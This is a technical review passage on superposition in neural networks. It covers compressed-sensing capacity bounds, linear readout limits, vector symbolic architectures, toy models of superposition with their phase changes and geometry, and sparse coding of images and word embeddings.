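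For any one choice of 2k columns, the chance that a random D distorts lengths badly falls exponentially as m grows. The number of choices grows roughly as exp(2k log(n/k)). Once m is larger than a suitable constant times k log(n/k), the chance of failure for one choice multiplied by the number of choices is small, so D most likely works for every choice at once. Liu and colleagues apply the same condition to neural networks in superposition. If a reader already knew which k features were active, k dimensions would be enough, so the factor of log(n/k) comes from having to find them.

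The standard way to recover x is to choose, from all the lists of strengths that would produce h, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The earlier vector (0.6, 0.8) might mean one feature at strength 1 or two features at 0.6 and 0.8. The sums are 1 and 1.4, so this method chooses the single feature. Looking directly for the list with the fewest active features would mean searching through an enormous number of combinations, whereas computers can minimise the sum efficiently. Another method, matching pursuit, finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts its contribution from h, and repeats the process on what is left.

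All of these methods are nonlinear, and exact recovery requires this. A linear readout of a sum is the sum of the separate readouts, and every input is a sum of inputs with one active feature. A linear readout that was exact for each single feature would therefore be exact for every combination, however dense. That is impossible when there are more features than dimensions, because some dense combinations produce the same vector. In the plane, for example, the three arrows add up to zero, which is also the vector when no feature is active.

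For a fixed k, the formula lets the number of features grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is misleading if k grows as well. If each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, about k = pn features are active at once, and the requirement becomes roughly

m ≥ n p log(1/p).

The number of features is then only proportional to the number of dimensions, though the factor may be large. With the constant in the formula set to 1, about 22 features fit per dimension if each is active on one input in a hundred, and about 145 if each is active on one in a thousand. The number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions only if features become rarer as their number grows.

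### What a single linear readout can recover

A layer of a neural network can use only weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function, far less than these algorithms use. Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that h = Dx. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, some weighted sum of the entries of h gives its strength to within a small error ε. The second claim is much more demanding. On the order of k² log n dimensions are enough for a linear readout to work for every possible set of k active features with strengths between −1 and 1, and nearly that many are necessary.

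The first half of this result comes from the worst case, in which all k interfering features shift a reading in the same direction. If every dot product is smaller than ε/k, the sum of k of them stays below ε. Random directions can keep every dot product below μ in a number of dimensions proportional to 1/μ², so setting μ = ε/k gives the k² factor.

The second half is harder, because a readout doesn't have to use the feature's own direction. With the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the readout vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, although the two directions are far from orthogonal. Garg and colleagues consider the table of dot products between every readout vector and every feature direction. The rank of this table (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most m. Noga Alon had proved that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere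 must have a high rank. If m is too small, every large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that some feature receives interference of more than ε/k from each of at least 2k others. For at least k of these, the interference has the same sign, so when they are all active, the reading is wrong by more than ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout hardly helps. Neither can reverse the order of two readings, so if no threshold separated the active cases from the inactive ones before, none will afterwards.

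The proof also shows that superposition needs each feature's direction to be nearly orthogonal to the readout vectors of the other features, not necessarily to their directions. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme example by adding the same large vector to every direction. All the directions then point almost the same way, but the readouts still work because the readout vectors are nearly orthogonal to the added vector. High average similarities like those in GPT-2 would therefore be compatible with accurate reading even if they did hold between features. However, if all direction and readout vectors must have a length close to 1, such arrangements are impossible and the directions have to be nearly orthogonal.

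A guarantee for every set of k features includes the unluckiest set, which a network may never meet. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead about one set, chosen before the random directions are drawn. Without noise, all readings are accurate to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

This grows with k rather than k². For a million features with 50 active, it gives about 7,600 dimensions for an error of at most ½ and a 1% chance of failure. The random construction of Garg and colleagues requires about 645,000 dimensions to cover every set of 50. Both figures are conservative, since by the estimates in the table above, 4,096 dimensions would produce only about three errors among a million features.

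| Readout | Sets of k features it must handle | Dimensions needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, such as the smallest sum | every set | k log(n/k) |
| Linear | every set | at least (k²/log k) log(n/k), at most k² log n |
| Linear | one given set, with high probability | k log n |

A linear readout is much less precise than compressed sensing, although the two look almost equally good in the last row. Compressed sensing recovers the strengths exactly, while the linear formula includes a factor of 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Reducing ε from ½ to 0.1 multiplies the number of dimensions by 25, to about 190,000 in the same example. With a linear readout, it is therefore much easier to tell whether a feature is active than how active it is.

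The last row is probably the most relevant to language models, because they have to handle the text they actually receive. But it assumes that the directions don't depend on which features occur together, and in a trained network they might. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and could have similar directions that reinforce each other. That helps with ordinary text but could hurt with "Christmas in July". A trained network might therefore do better than one with random directions on familiar combinations of features and worse on unusual ones.

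The next layer also can't read all the features at once, even if it can read any one of them. It computes only as many weighted sums as it has units, so in one step it can pick out only a small share of a million features. Several layers together could go beyond linear reading. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out an iterative nonlinear recovery method, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary training makes them use it.

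### Sums of random vectors and clean-up memory

Researchers were storing sums of nearly orthogonal vectors long before Elhage and colleagues gave "superposition" its newer meaning. From the 1990s, Tony Plate, Pentti Kanerva, Ross Gayler and others developed a family of methods that Gayler named vector symbolic architectures. *Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars* (beim Graben, Huber and colleagues, 2020) traces the family back to Smolensky's work. In these architectures, the designer gives every symbol a long random vector and stores a collection of symbols as the sum of their vectors. A separate operation, such as circular convolution in Plate's version, binds fillers to roles.

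These methods rely on the same geometry as the superposition hypothesis. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calls random high-dimensional vectors "pseudo-orthogonal" and notes that some crosstalk always remains when one reads a symbol from a sum. The architectures remove this crosstalk with a clean-up memory, which stores the exact vector of every symbol. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) describes the basic form, which takes the dot product of a noisy vector with every stored vector and returns the best match. If a query produces the vector for "cats" plus some noise, the memory returns the exact vector for "cats", so the noise does not carry over into the next step.

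Picking the best match is nonlinear, like the ReLU in the plane, but it compares all the symbols with one another and needs the complete list of their vectors. For a million symbols in 4,096 dimensions, that list contains about four billion numbers. The sum is compact only because the information about what each direction means is stored elsewhere. In a neural network, the weights would have to hold that information.

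A simpler readout counts a symbol as present if its reading exceeds half of the full value. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, calculated how many dimensions random codes need for this to succeed. If every set of k symbols must be readable, the number grows with k². If any one given set only has to be readable with high probability, order k log n dimensions are enough. Apart from an allowance for noise, the condition behind the second result is the formula Vompa derived for neural networks six years later, and Vompa notes that the scaling matches. Thomas and colleagues credit Plate and others with earlier calculations that also found linear growth in k.

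A variant uses sparse vectors of zeros and ones, in which an entry of the combined vector is 1 if it is 1 for any stored item. This is essentially a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that programmers use to check whether an item belongs to a set. The memory of DCPS works in nearly the same way, except that a Bloom filter chooses the entries for each item without regard to similarity between items.

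Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, calculated how much such a sum can hold. They considered a sequence of k symbols, each from a vocabulary of n. A network transforms each symbol's random vector in a way that depends on its position, for example by shuffling the coordinates, and adds the results. To read a position, it reverses the transformation for that position, takes the dot product with all n vectors and picks the largest. The right symbol has an average reading of 1 and the others of 0, and all the readings fluctuate by about √(k/m). Accuracy therefore depends only on the ratio m/k and the size of the vocabulary. For a small error rate q, the relation is approximately

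m/k = 4 [ln(n − 1) − ln(2q)].

At an error rate of 1%, a vocabulary of 1,000 symbols needs about 43 dimensions for each stored symbol, and a vocabulary of a million needs about 71. A vector of 4,096 numbers can hold about 95 symbols from the smaller vocabulary or 58 from the larger one, so making the vocabulary a thousand times larger reduces capacity by only about 40%. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) reports that Plate had reached the same conclusion in general form, finding that the clean-up memory can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions without loss of accuracy.

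The formula held for every architecture Frady and colleagues examined, whatever the distribution of the random numbers. They also considered sequences that meet the sparsity condition because most of their positions are empty. Only the symbols present cause crosstalk, so the interference depends on how many there are, not on the length of the sequence.

Estimates of the total capacity have risen with better analysis and better readouts. Plate showed in 1993 that a sum can store at least 0.16 bits per unit, and the 2017 theory estimated about 0.5 for many architectures. As in compressed sensing, a more sophisticated readout can recover more information from the same kind of sum. Methods that go beyond picking the best match have reached 1.2 and then 1.4 bits per unit, according to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021).

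### Assigned and learned directions

The older work is therefore ahead of the superposition hypothesis on claim (b). By 2018, researchers had formulas for how many items a sum of nearly orthogonal vectors can hold, and they had established through compressed sensing what an ideal readout could recover. Elhage and colleagues said that the idea was not novel and was very closely related to compressed sensing.

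Neither field had shown that a network would arrive at such a code by itself. In a vector symbolic architecture, the designer draws the directions at random and stores the complete list in the clean-up memory. In compressed sensing, the recovery method starts from a known matrix. Elhage and colleagues name this as one of the differences from their own small networks, which learn the matrix and have only a single layer to undo it. The features in these networks also differ in importance, so a network may leave some of them out entirely, whereas the designer of a symbolic memory wants to retrieve every symbol.

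Random directions work without any knowledge of the features, but they make all features equally unlike one another. This gives up the generalisation between similar items that Hinton and colleagues wanted from overlapping patterns. Choosing directions at random also misses opportunities to reduce interference. Half of all random dot products are positive, and a plain ReLU does not remove the interference they cause, whereas in the 120° arrangement all the dot products between different features are negative. Three random directions in a plane would almost never form that arrangement, so a network that uses it must have learned it in training.

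## When a trained network stores more features than dimensions

Claim (c) is that training produces packed codes when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues tested it on networks small enough for them to inspect every direction. When the features were sparse enough, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

### A network that compresses a list of features

Each input x is a list of n numbers, the strengths of n features. A feature is active with probability p, in which case its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its strength is zero. In most of the experiments, all features have the same p and are active independently of one another. The network compresses the list into a vector h of only m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

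h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here W is the dictionary, which earlier equations called D, and its column wᵢ is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns exchanged) takes the dot product of h with every direction, so the network reads each feature along its own direction. The vector b adds a constant, called a bias, to each reading. A reply to a reader of the blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* gives two reasons for including the bias. A positive bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not store, and a negative bias pushes small false signals below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

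Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

A feature's importance represents how much it would help with a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector helps an image classifier distinguish dog breeds. As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear version of the same network by removing the ReLU.

One of the smallest examples in "Toy Models of Superposition" has five features of different importance in two dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, the network stored the two most important ones along orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was active on 20% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

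Another experiment had 20 features in five dimensions, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear control stored the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active, but stored more features as they became sparser. The less important features began to share dimensions first, again as opposite pairs. In the sparsest runs, all the features shared dimensions, some of the interference was positive, and the biases were negative. The pattern looked the same with 80 features in 20 dimensions, each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before.

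Because the control network had the same data and the same bottleneck as the other network, the comparison shows that compression alone does not produce superposition. Superposition also requires sparse features and a nonlinear readout.

### Two features in one dimension

The reason is easiest to see with two equally important features and a single dimension. The network could store the first feature exactly and drop the second. Its best constant guess for the second is the average strength, p/2, and the expected squared error is then the variance of that feature. The average of the squared strength is p/3, so dropping a feature costs

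p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, the network could give the features the opposite directions +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The two outputs are then ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, the stronger one appears too weak by the strength of the weaker one, and the weaker one appears to be absent. Each output is therefore wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6, there are two outputs, and both features are active with probability p², so packing costs

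p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

Packing is cheaper when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of packing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Dropping a feature adds an expected error roughly proportional to p, the probability that the feature is active, because the network makes an error whenever it is active. Packing two features into one dimension adds an expected error proportional to p², because errors occur only when both are active. Packing therefore produces much less error when features are rare. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) applies the same comparison to any number of rare, independent features. If each of a network's m dimensions holds one feature, the network can always reduce its error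 by storing one more feature opposite an existing one.

The threshold is lower if one feature is less important. If its importance is I ≤ 1 and the other feature's importance is 1, the same calculation gives p < 4I/(2 + 5I). For example, a feature a tenth as important as the other is worth packing only if p is below 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying p from 1 to 0.01 and the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10. For each setting, they trained ten networks and discarded the worst. The second feature ended up with no direction, a direction opposite the first feature's, or the whole dimension to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and roughly matched those calculated from the exact losses. They call this a phase change, meaning that the best arrangement changes abruptly even if p changes gradually.

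The calculation compares only two fixed arrangements, so 4/7 is not the exact boundary for trained networks. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without biases and found another solution, which occurs when both features are important and often active. The features have nearly the same direction, with a weight of about 0.7 each, and the network outputs the average of their strengths for both. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature with the best bias. Small changes in the weights can also reduce the loss from packing slightly below p²/3.

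The type of feature also affects the threshold. Shi and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1. Packing has an expected loss of 2p², since both outputs are wrong by 1 whenever both features are active. Dropping a feature and always guessing 0 has an expected loss of p, which puts the threshold at ½. Guessing the average instead reduces the loss from dropping to p(1 − p) and the threshold to ⅓.

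Their example also shows why the linear control never stores more features than it has dimensions. The best linear readout from h = x₁ − x₂ accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The unexplained halves add up to the variance of one feature, so the total error is the same as if the model had stored one feature and dropped the other.

### Feature benefit and interference

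For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues describe a trade between two quantities. They adapted a result by Andrew Saxe and colleagues about linear networks, which gives the loss as approximately

Elhage and colleagues call the first of its two sums feature benefit and the second interference:

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum is the part of the loss that the network can remove by storing features. A feature contributes Iᵢ if its direction has length 0 and nothing if the length is 1. The second sum grows with the overlap between directions.

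If a network has three equally important features in a plane, dropping one gives a loss of 1. Representing all three with directions of length 1, spaced 120° apart, makes the first sum zero, but the second has six terms of ¼ each, so the loss is 1.5. Shortening all three directions reduces the loss, but never below 1. In general, a linear network with n equally important features and m dimensions cannot have a loss below n − m, which is the loss from storing m features and dropping the rest.

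A ReLU changes the second sum. On an input with a single active feature, at strength 1, the loss averaged over the choice of feature is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

Negative dot products now add nothing to the loss, so the three directions at 120° have a total loss of zero. A negative bias also removes small positive interference. It makes the readings of active features too low, but the network can compensate by lengthening those features' vectors.

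The full loss is a weighted sum of the losses for inputs with zero, one, two or more active features. As features become rarer, the inputs with at most one active feature dominate. The linear control does not benefit from this, but in the network with the ReLU, negative interference adds to the loss only when features are active together.

Interference also makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the inputs chosen to cause the largest possible errors. As superposition formed, the networks tested by Elhage and colleagues became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. An attacker can disturb the reading of one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it.

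### Triangles, pentagons and other shapes

If all the stored features are equally important and their directions have length 1, the only remaining problem is to arrange points on a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible. This resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel one another would settle on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues studied how 400 identical features are arranged in 30 dimensions.

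They first divided the number of dimensions by the approximate number of features stored. As the features became sparser, this ratio fell from 1, but it stayed close to ½ over a wide range. At that value, the network stores about 60 of the 400 features, in opposite pairs. To see how individual features share space, they defined

dimensionality of feature i = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A stored feature that is orthogonal to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature that the network drops has 0. In a pentagon, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the other two. The sum is then 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 2.5, which gives a dimensionality of ⅖.

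The dimensionalities in the trained networks clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dot products between features | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −⅓ | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −½ | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism (a cube-like solid with its top twisted) | 8 | 3 | positive and negative | ⅜ |

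A network with 30 dimensions can contain many such shapes, each in its own few dimensions and orthogonal to the rest. Only two other features then interfere with a feature in a triangle, however many the network stores, so several interfering features are less likely to be active at once.

Differences between features distort the shapes they form. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and then changed how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from it when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

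Training did not always find the best arrangement. To get clean results in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. In larger networks, the loss fell suddenly when features jumped from one dimensionality to another during training. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, replicated the basic results. The Redwood group also found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so the conditions for superposition depend on the type of network as well as the data.

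These networks do not yet explain polysemantic neurons, because the units of h, like the coordinates of the residual stream, are not privileged over other directions. Elhage and colleagues therefore also applied a ReLU to h, in networks with ten features and five units. With dense features, each unit represented one feature. As the features became sparser, more units represented several. Real networks also contain both kinds of neuron, but the setup is artificial because the extra ReLU does nothing useful for the task. When the units had biases, training set the biases to keep the units positive, where a ReLU has no effect. In a further experiment, the network computes absolute values, a task for which the ReLU is useful.

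### When features occur together

Real features often occur together, although it is convenient to assume that they are independent. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, tend to appear in the same images. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on data in which certain features were always active together. If the network had enough room, it gave these features orthogonal directions. With less room, it placed them side by side, so that their interference was positive. When it could not fit both features of a pair, it used one direction for their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

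In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied correlations from real text by training networks to compress lists of the words in passages from the internet. The networks arranged words according to how often they occur together, so that interference between words in the same passage strengthened the correct readings. The ReLUs still prevented most false readings of absent words. Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December" illustrates the same effect. Prieto and colleagues conclude that the usual account, in which interference is noise and features form regular shapes, is incomplete for realistic data.

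This brings superposition closer to the distributed codes of the 1980s, whose designers gave similar items overlapping patterns. In the experiments with words, training produced useful overlaps from the statistics of the text. Overlap in the older codes helped a network to generalise, whereas overlap between word directions helps it to reconstruct a passage from a vector with too few dimensions to give each word its own.

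*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference. Incidental interference arises when features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" share dimensions only because they almost never occur together. Structural interference reflects relations between features, which are lost when a method lists the features as independent directions.

### Packing at a larger scale

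Pentagons and triangles are easy to see in a few dimensions. Guo and colleagues studied 10,000 features, of which about 50 are active at once. They used the same network, made all features equally important, and varied the network's width (its number of dimensions).

Narrow networks stored only some of the features, although all of them were identical. The directions split into a group of nearly equal length and a group with almost no length. As the width increased, the first group grew, until the network stored every feature. At every width, the network stored more features than it had dimensions. If E is the average number of active features, the width at which all n features are stored grows roughly as

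E log(n/E).

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this expression is about 265, though the actual width also depends on a constant factor. The formula for the number of dimensions needed in compressed sensing has the same form. Guo and colleagues derive the expression by comparing the loss from dropping a feature, which does not depend on the width, with the loss from interference, which falls as the network gets wider. A feature is worth storing once interference adds less loss than dropping the feature would.

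Their theory treats the interference as random noise and calculates its size from the smallest average overlap between feature directions that geometry permits. When there are many more features than dimensions, random directions overlap by almost the same amount. The theory predicts the behaviour of trained networks well, although their loss is slightly lower than predicted. At this scale, then, the directions learned for identical and independent features are hardly better packed than random ones.

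When some features are more frequent than others, training has an advantage over assigning random directions without knowing the frequencies. The network stores the frequent features first and gives them more room, which lowers the total loss.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) proposes that superposition is one cause of scaling laws, the regular decrease in language models' loss as they grow. In its experiments, networks with 10 to 100 dimensions stored up to 1,000 features that differed in frequency. The researchers varied the amount of superposition, without changing the data, by adjusting a training setting that makes weights shrink or grow. With little superposition, the loss came mainly from features the network did not store, so it depended on their frequency. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a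 wide range of feature frequencies.

This part of the loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the network's width, because the typical dot product between random directions is 1/√m and the squared error depends on its square. Doubling the width therefore halves this part of the loss. Guo and colleagues find the same relation in their experiments, but only in networks wide enough to store all the features.

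Four families of open language models show a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues note that the models' loss falls roughly as the inverse of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1, but that the fit does not identify the mechanism. Other causes could produce a similar exponent. The toy networks also minimise a squared error, whereas language models learn to predict the next token. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other losses and architectures. They also mention a test by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width, the loss did not fall beneath a certain floor, as expected if the networks had to drop some features. This is better evidence than the exponent alone, because the theory predicts a change at a particular width.

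### What Elhage and colleagues claimed as new

Elhage and colleagues wrote that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea". They said their main contribution for researchers who study the inner workings of networks was to demonstrate directly that it occurs in a trained network under fairly natural conditions, which they knew of no earlier work doing unambiguously. They also claimed to have developed a theory of when and why superposition occurs and to have discovered its geometric structure. A later version of the paper adds that sparse features in superposition are the "ground truth" of these networks, not just a convenient way to describe them.

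The two versions give different histories of the idea. The first, from September 2022, traces it to two separate origins. One is the study of polysemantic neurons, from which Chris Olah and colleagues had developed the superposition hypothesis by 2020. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, for instance, other neurons active at the same time could show which is present. The other origin is research by Cheung and colleagues on storing several complete models in the same set of weights.

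The later version begins instead with the suggestion by Arora and colleagues that word vectors are sums of sparse components. It credits Gabriel Goh with extending this idea to other kinds of vectors and exploring it in more detail. Guo and colleagues also trace the idea to research on word vectors, and cite Goh's *Decoding the Thought Vector* from 2016. Researchers therefore reached the hypothesis both from word vectors, whose units have no special meaning, and from neurons that each seemed to represent several things.

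In the first version, Elhage and colleagues credit Olshausen's vision research for the idea that natural features are sparse, and they describe finding feature directions in a trained network as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. The later version adds a separate section on sparse coding, which describes it as probably the most natural mathematical formulation of that search.

Elhage and colleagues say their work differs from the neuroscience they had read because it treats the chance that features occur together as a central concept. That may be a fair contrast with the neuroscience, but it does not hold for older research on artificial networks. Hinton and colleagues had explained why coarse codes fail when too many items are present at once, and Touretzky and Hinton had measured the effect. Neither group had let training choose the code and then varied sparsity to see when the network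 began to store more features than it had dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues do not mention tensor product representations in the paper's discussion of related work, and neither do the outside researchers whose comments were published with it. The closest connection is in a list that Elhage and colleagues added after readers wrote to them. The list includes vector symbolic architectures, whose use of nearly orthogonal vectors they call closely related to superposition. It also includes frames, a mathematical generalisation of coordinate systems. The three directions at 120° are a known example, called the "Mercedes-Benz frame". They say they do not understand this research deeply enough to review it in detail. A reader of the LessWrong forum post *alternative models of superposition* also pointed out the link to vector symbolic architectures, and listed binding among their basic operations.

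### Features chosen in advance

In the toy model, the features are the n numbers in the input. The researchers choose these features, how often each is active and how much each matters, and they train the network to reproduce all of them. Training determines only which features the network stores and in which directions. The experiments therefore support a conditional version of claim (c), that if a network has to retain many sparse features and reads them in this way, training tends to pack them into fewer dimensions. They do not show that the information in a language model consists of such features.

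Elhage and colleagues chose this design because nobody has a list of the true features of a real network. They argue that the toy model is still relevant because real networks resemble it in some ways. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. The toy model would predict this if the later layers represent more specific features, which are rarer. They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less certain about the shapes and the jumps during training. The similarities are only weak support, since polysemantic neurons could have other causes.

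Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer made the toy model somewhat more realistic by giving the network a dense mixture of the features instead of the features themselves. They also gave it enough neurons to avoid polysemantic neurons, and found a way to initialise and train it so that each neuron represented a single feature. In some cases, this did not seem to reduce performance. So initialisation and the number of neurons also affect whether features share neurons, even with the same data.

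Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe the toy model as the middle step between a theoretical hypothesis and a practical tool, the sparse autoencoder. The last step is harder than it appears from the toy network, where one can read the feature directions from the columns of W. In a language model, as Shi and colleagues point out, researchers first have to assume how properties of the input relate to the activations, and then estimate the directions.

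## Recovering sparse features, from images to language models

Claim (d) is that large language models contain packed codes. Researchers testing it can record only the activations h on many inputs, so they have to estimate both the dictionary D and the strengths x. The recovery methods of compressed sensing are not enough because they require a known D. Sparse coding estimates both, and Olshausen and Field had a working method for photographs in 1996.

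### Learning a dictionary from photographs

Olshausen and Field took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American Northwest, so each patch was a vector h of 256 numbers. They looked for 192 components that could describe every patch accurately with only a few components active at a time. In the notation used so far, and ignoring constant factors, their method minimises

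E = ½‖h − Dx‖² + λ Σᵢ S(xᵢ).

The first term is the squared error of the description. The second is a penalty that rises when activity is spread across many components, and λ sets the balance between them. Olshausen and Field tried several functions for S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), with similar results. With |x|, the penalty is the same sum of absolute values that compressed sensing minimises.

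The method has two nested loops. The inner loop keeps D fixed and finds the strengths for one patch. Each strength xᵢ changes at the rate

dᵢ · h − Σⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)xⱼ − λS′(xᵢ).

The first part measures how well component i matches the patch. The second subtracts what the active components, including i itself, already account for. The third pulls component i's strength towards zero.

For example, with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) and h = (0.6, 0.8), the matches are 0.6, 1 and 0.8, so all three strengths start to rise from zero. The second rises fastest and suppresses the other two, because its direction overlaps with both of theirs. With S = |x| and λ = 0.1, the strengths settle at 0, 0.9 and 0. The loop therefore reconstructs h with one feature instead of a mixture of the other two, though the penalty makes that feature's strength slightly too low.

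The outer loop improves D after every 100 patches by moving each component a little towards the part of the patches that the description missed while that component was active. It also controls the components' lengths, because otherwise they could grow while the strengths shrank, which would lower the penalty without making the description sparser.

Olshausen and Field started with random components, which settled after about 400,000 image patches. Most of the learned components were small, oriented patterns, each confined to one part of the patch. Their length averaged 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 times for the receptive fields of simple cells. The remaining error was 10% of the variance of the images.

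Two comparisons help show that the components reflect real structure. In the first, Olshausen and Field made artificial images by adding up a few known patterns, and the method recovered those patterns even when they overlapped. In the second, they applied principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal components that capture as much variance as possible. Its components extended across the whole patch and looked the same for noise with the same pixel correlations as the photographs, so they reflected nothing specific to natural scenes.

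The learned dictionary had only three quarters as many components as pixels. In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field studied overcomplete dictionaries, which they defined as having more components than the effective dimensionality of the images, rather than more components than pixels. If the components overlap and outnumber these dimensions, the inner loop activates only those needed to represent the image. A component's strength is then no longer a simple weighted sum of the pixels. Olshausen and Field suggested that this might explain why simple cells in the visual cortex also respond slightly nonlinearly.

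### Opposite roles for the neurons

In an overcomplete sparse code, the neurons are the entries of the long list x, which expands the image, whereas in superposition they are the entries of the short vector h. Olshausen and Field's components therefore corresponded to neurons, so they could test them against the receptive fields of real cells, which other scientists had measured independently. Researchers who apply the same method to a language model have no such measurements, and usually judge the features by whether they make sense to people.

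Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, set out the theory that connects the two fields. In their account, the world has many sparse properties, a network compresses them linearly into fewer dimensions, and sparse coding recovers them. For the linear step, they rely on a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify objects represents the properties behind its data linearly. They point out that the theorem does not cover superposition, because it requires as many dimensions as properties.

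They also tested directly whether representations combine by addition. An image model produced one vector for a picture of an elephant, another for a picture of a pink ball, and a third for a picture of both. The sum of the first two was close to the third, and the effect was statistically significant over ten such examples. This supports the idea that representations combine by addition, but not the idea that there are more features than dimensions.

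### Word senses as sparse sums

Researchers applied sparse coding to language well before Elhage and colleagues published their toy models. They started with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Manaal Faruqui and others, who asked people to find the word that did not belong in a group. People succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary embeddings and 71% of the time when they came from sparse codes of the same embeddings.

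Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used sparse coding to separate the senses of a word. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. They argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

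Under their mathematical model of text, the weight of each sense is its share of the word's occurrences.

To test this, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words whose two "senses" they knew in advance. They chose random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with a new word, and learned vectors for the new words. With ten pairs, the average cosine similarity between these vectors and the weighted sums that the theory predicted was about 0.9. It was still at least 0.75 when the new words replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

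Arora and colleagues did not know which senses made up a real word's vector, and they could not work them out from that vector alone, because it can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. They therefore described all words with the same limited set of directions, so that the clothing sense of "tie" would share a direction with words like "trousers" and "blouse". The embeddings had 300 dimensions. They used about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms, or nearly seven per dimension, and allowed at most five for each word.

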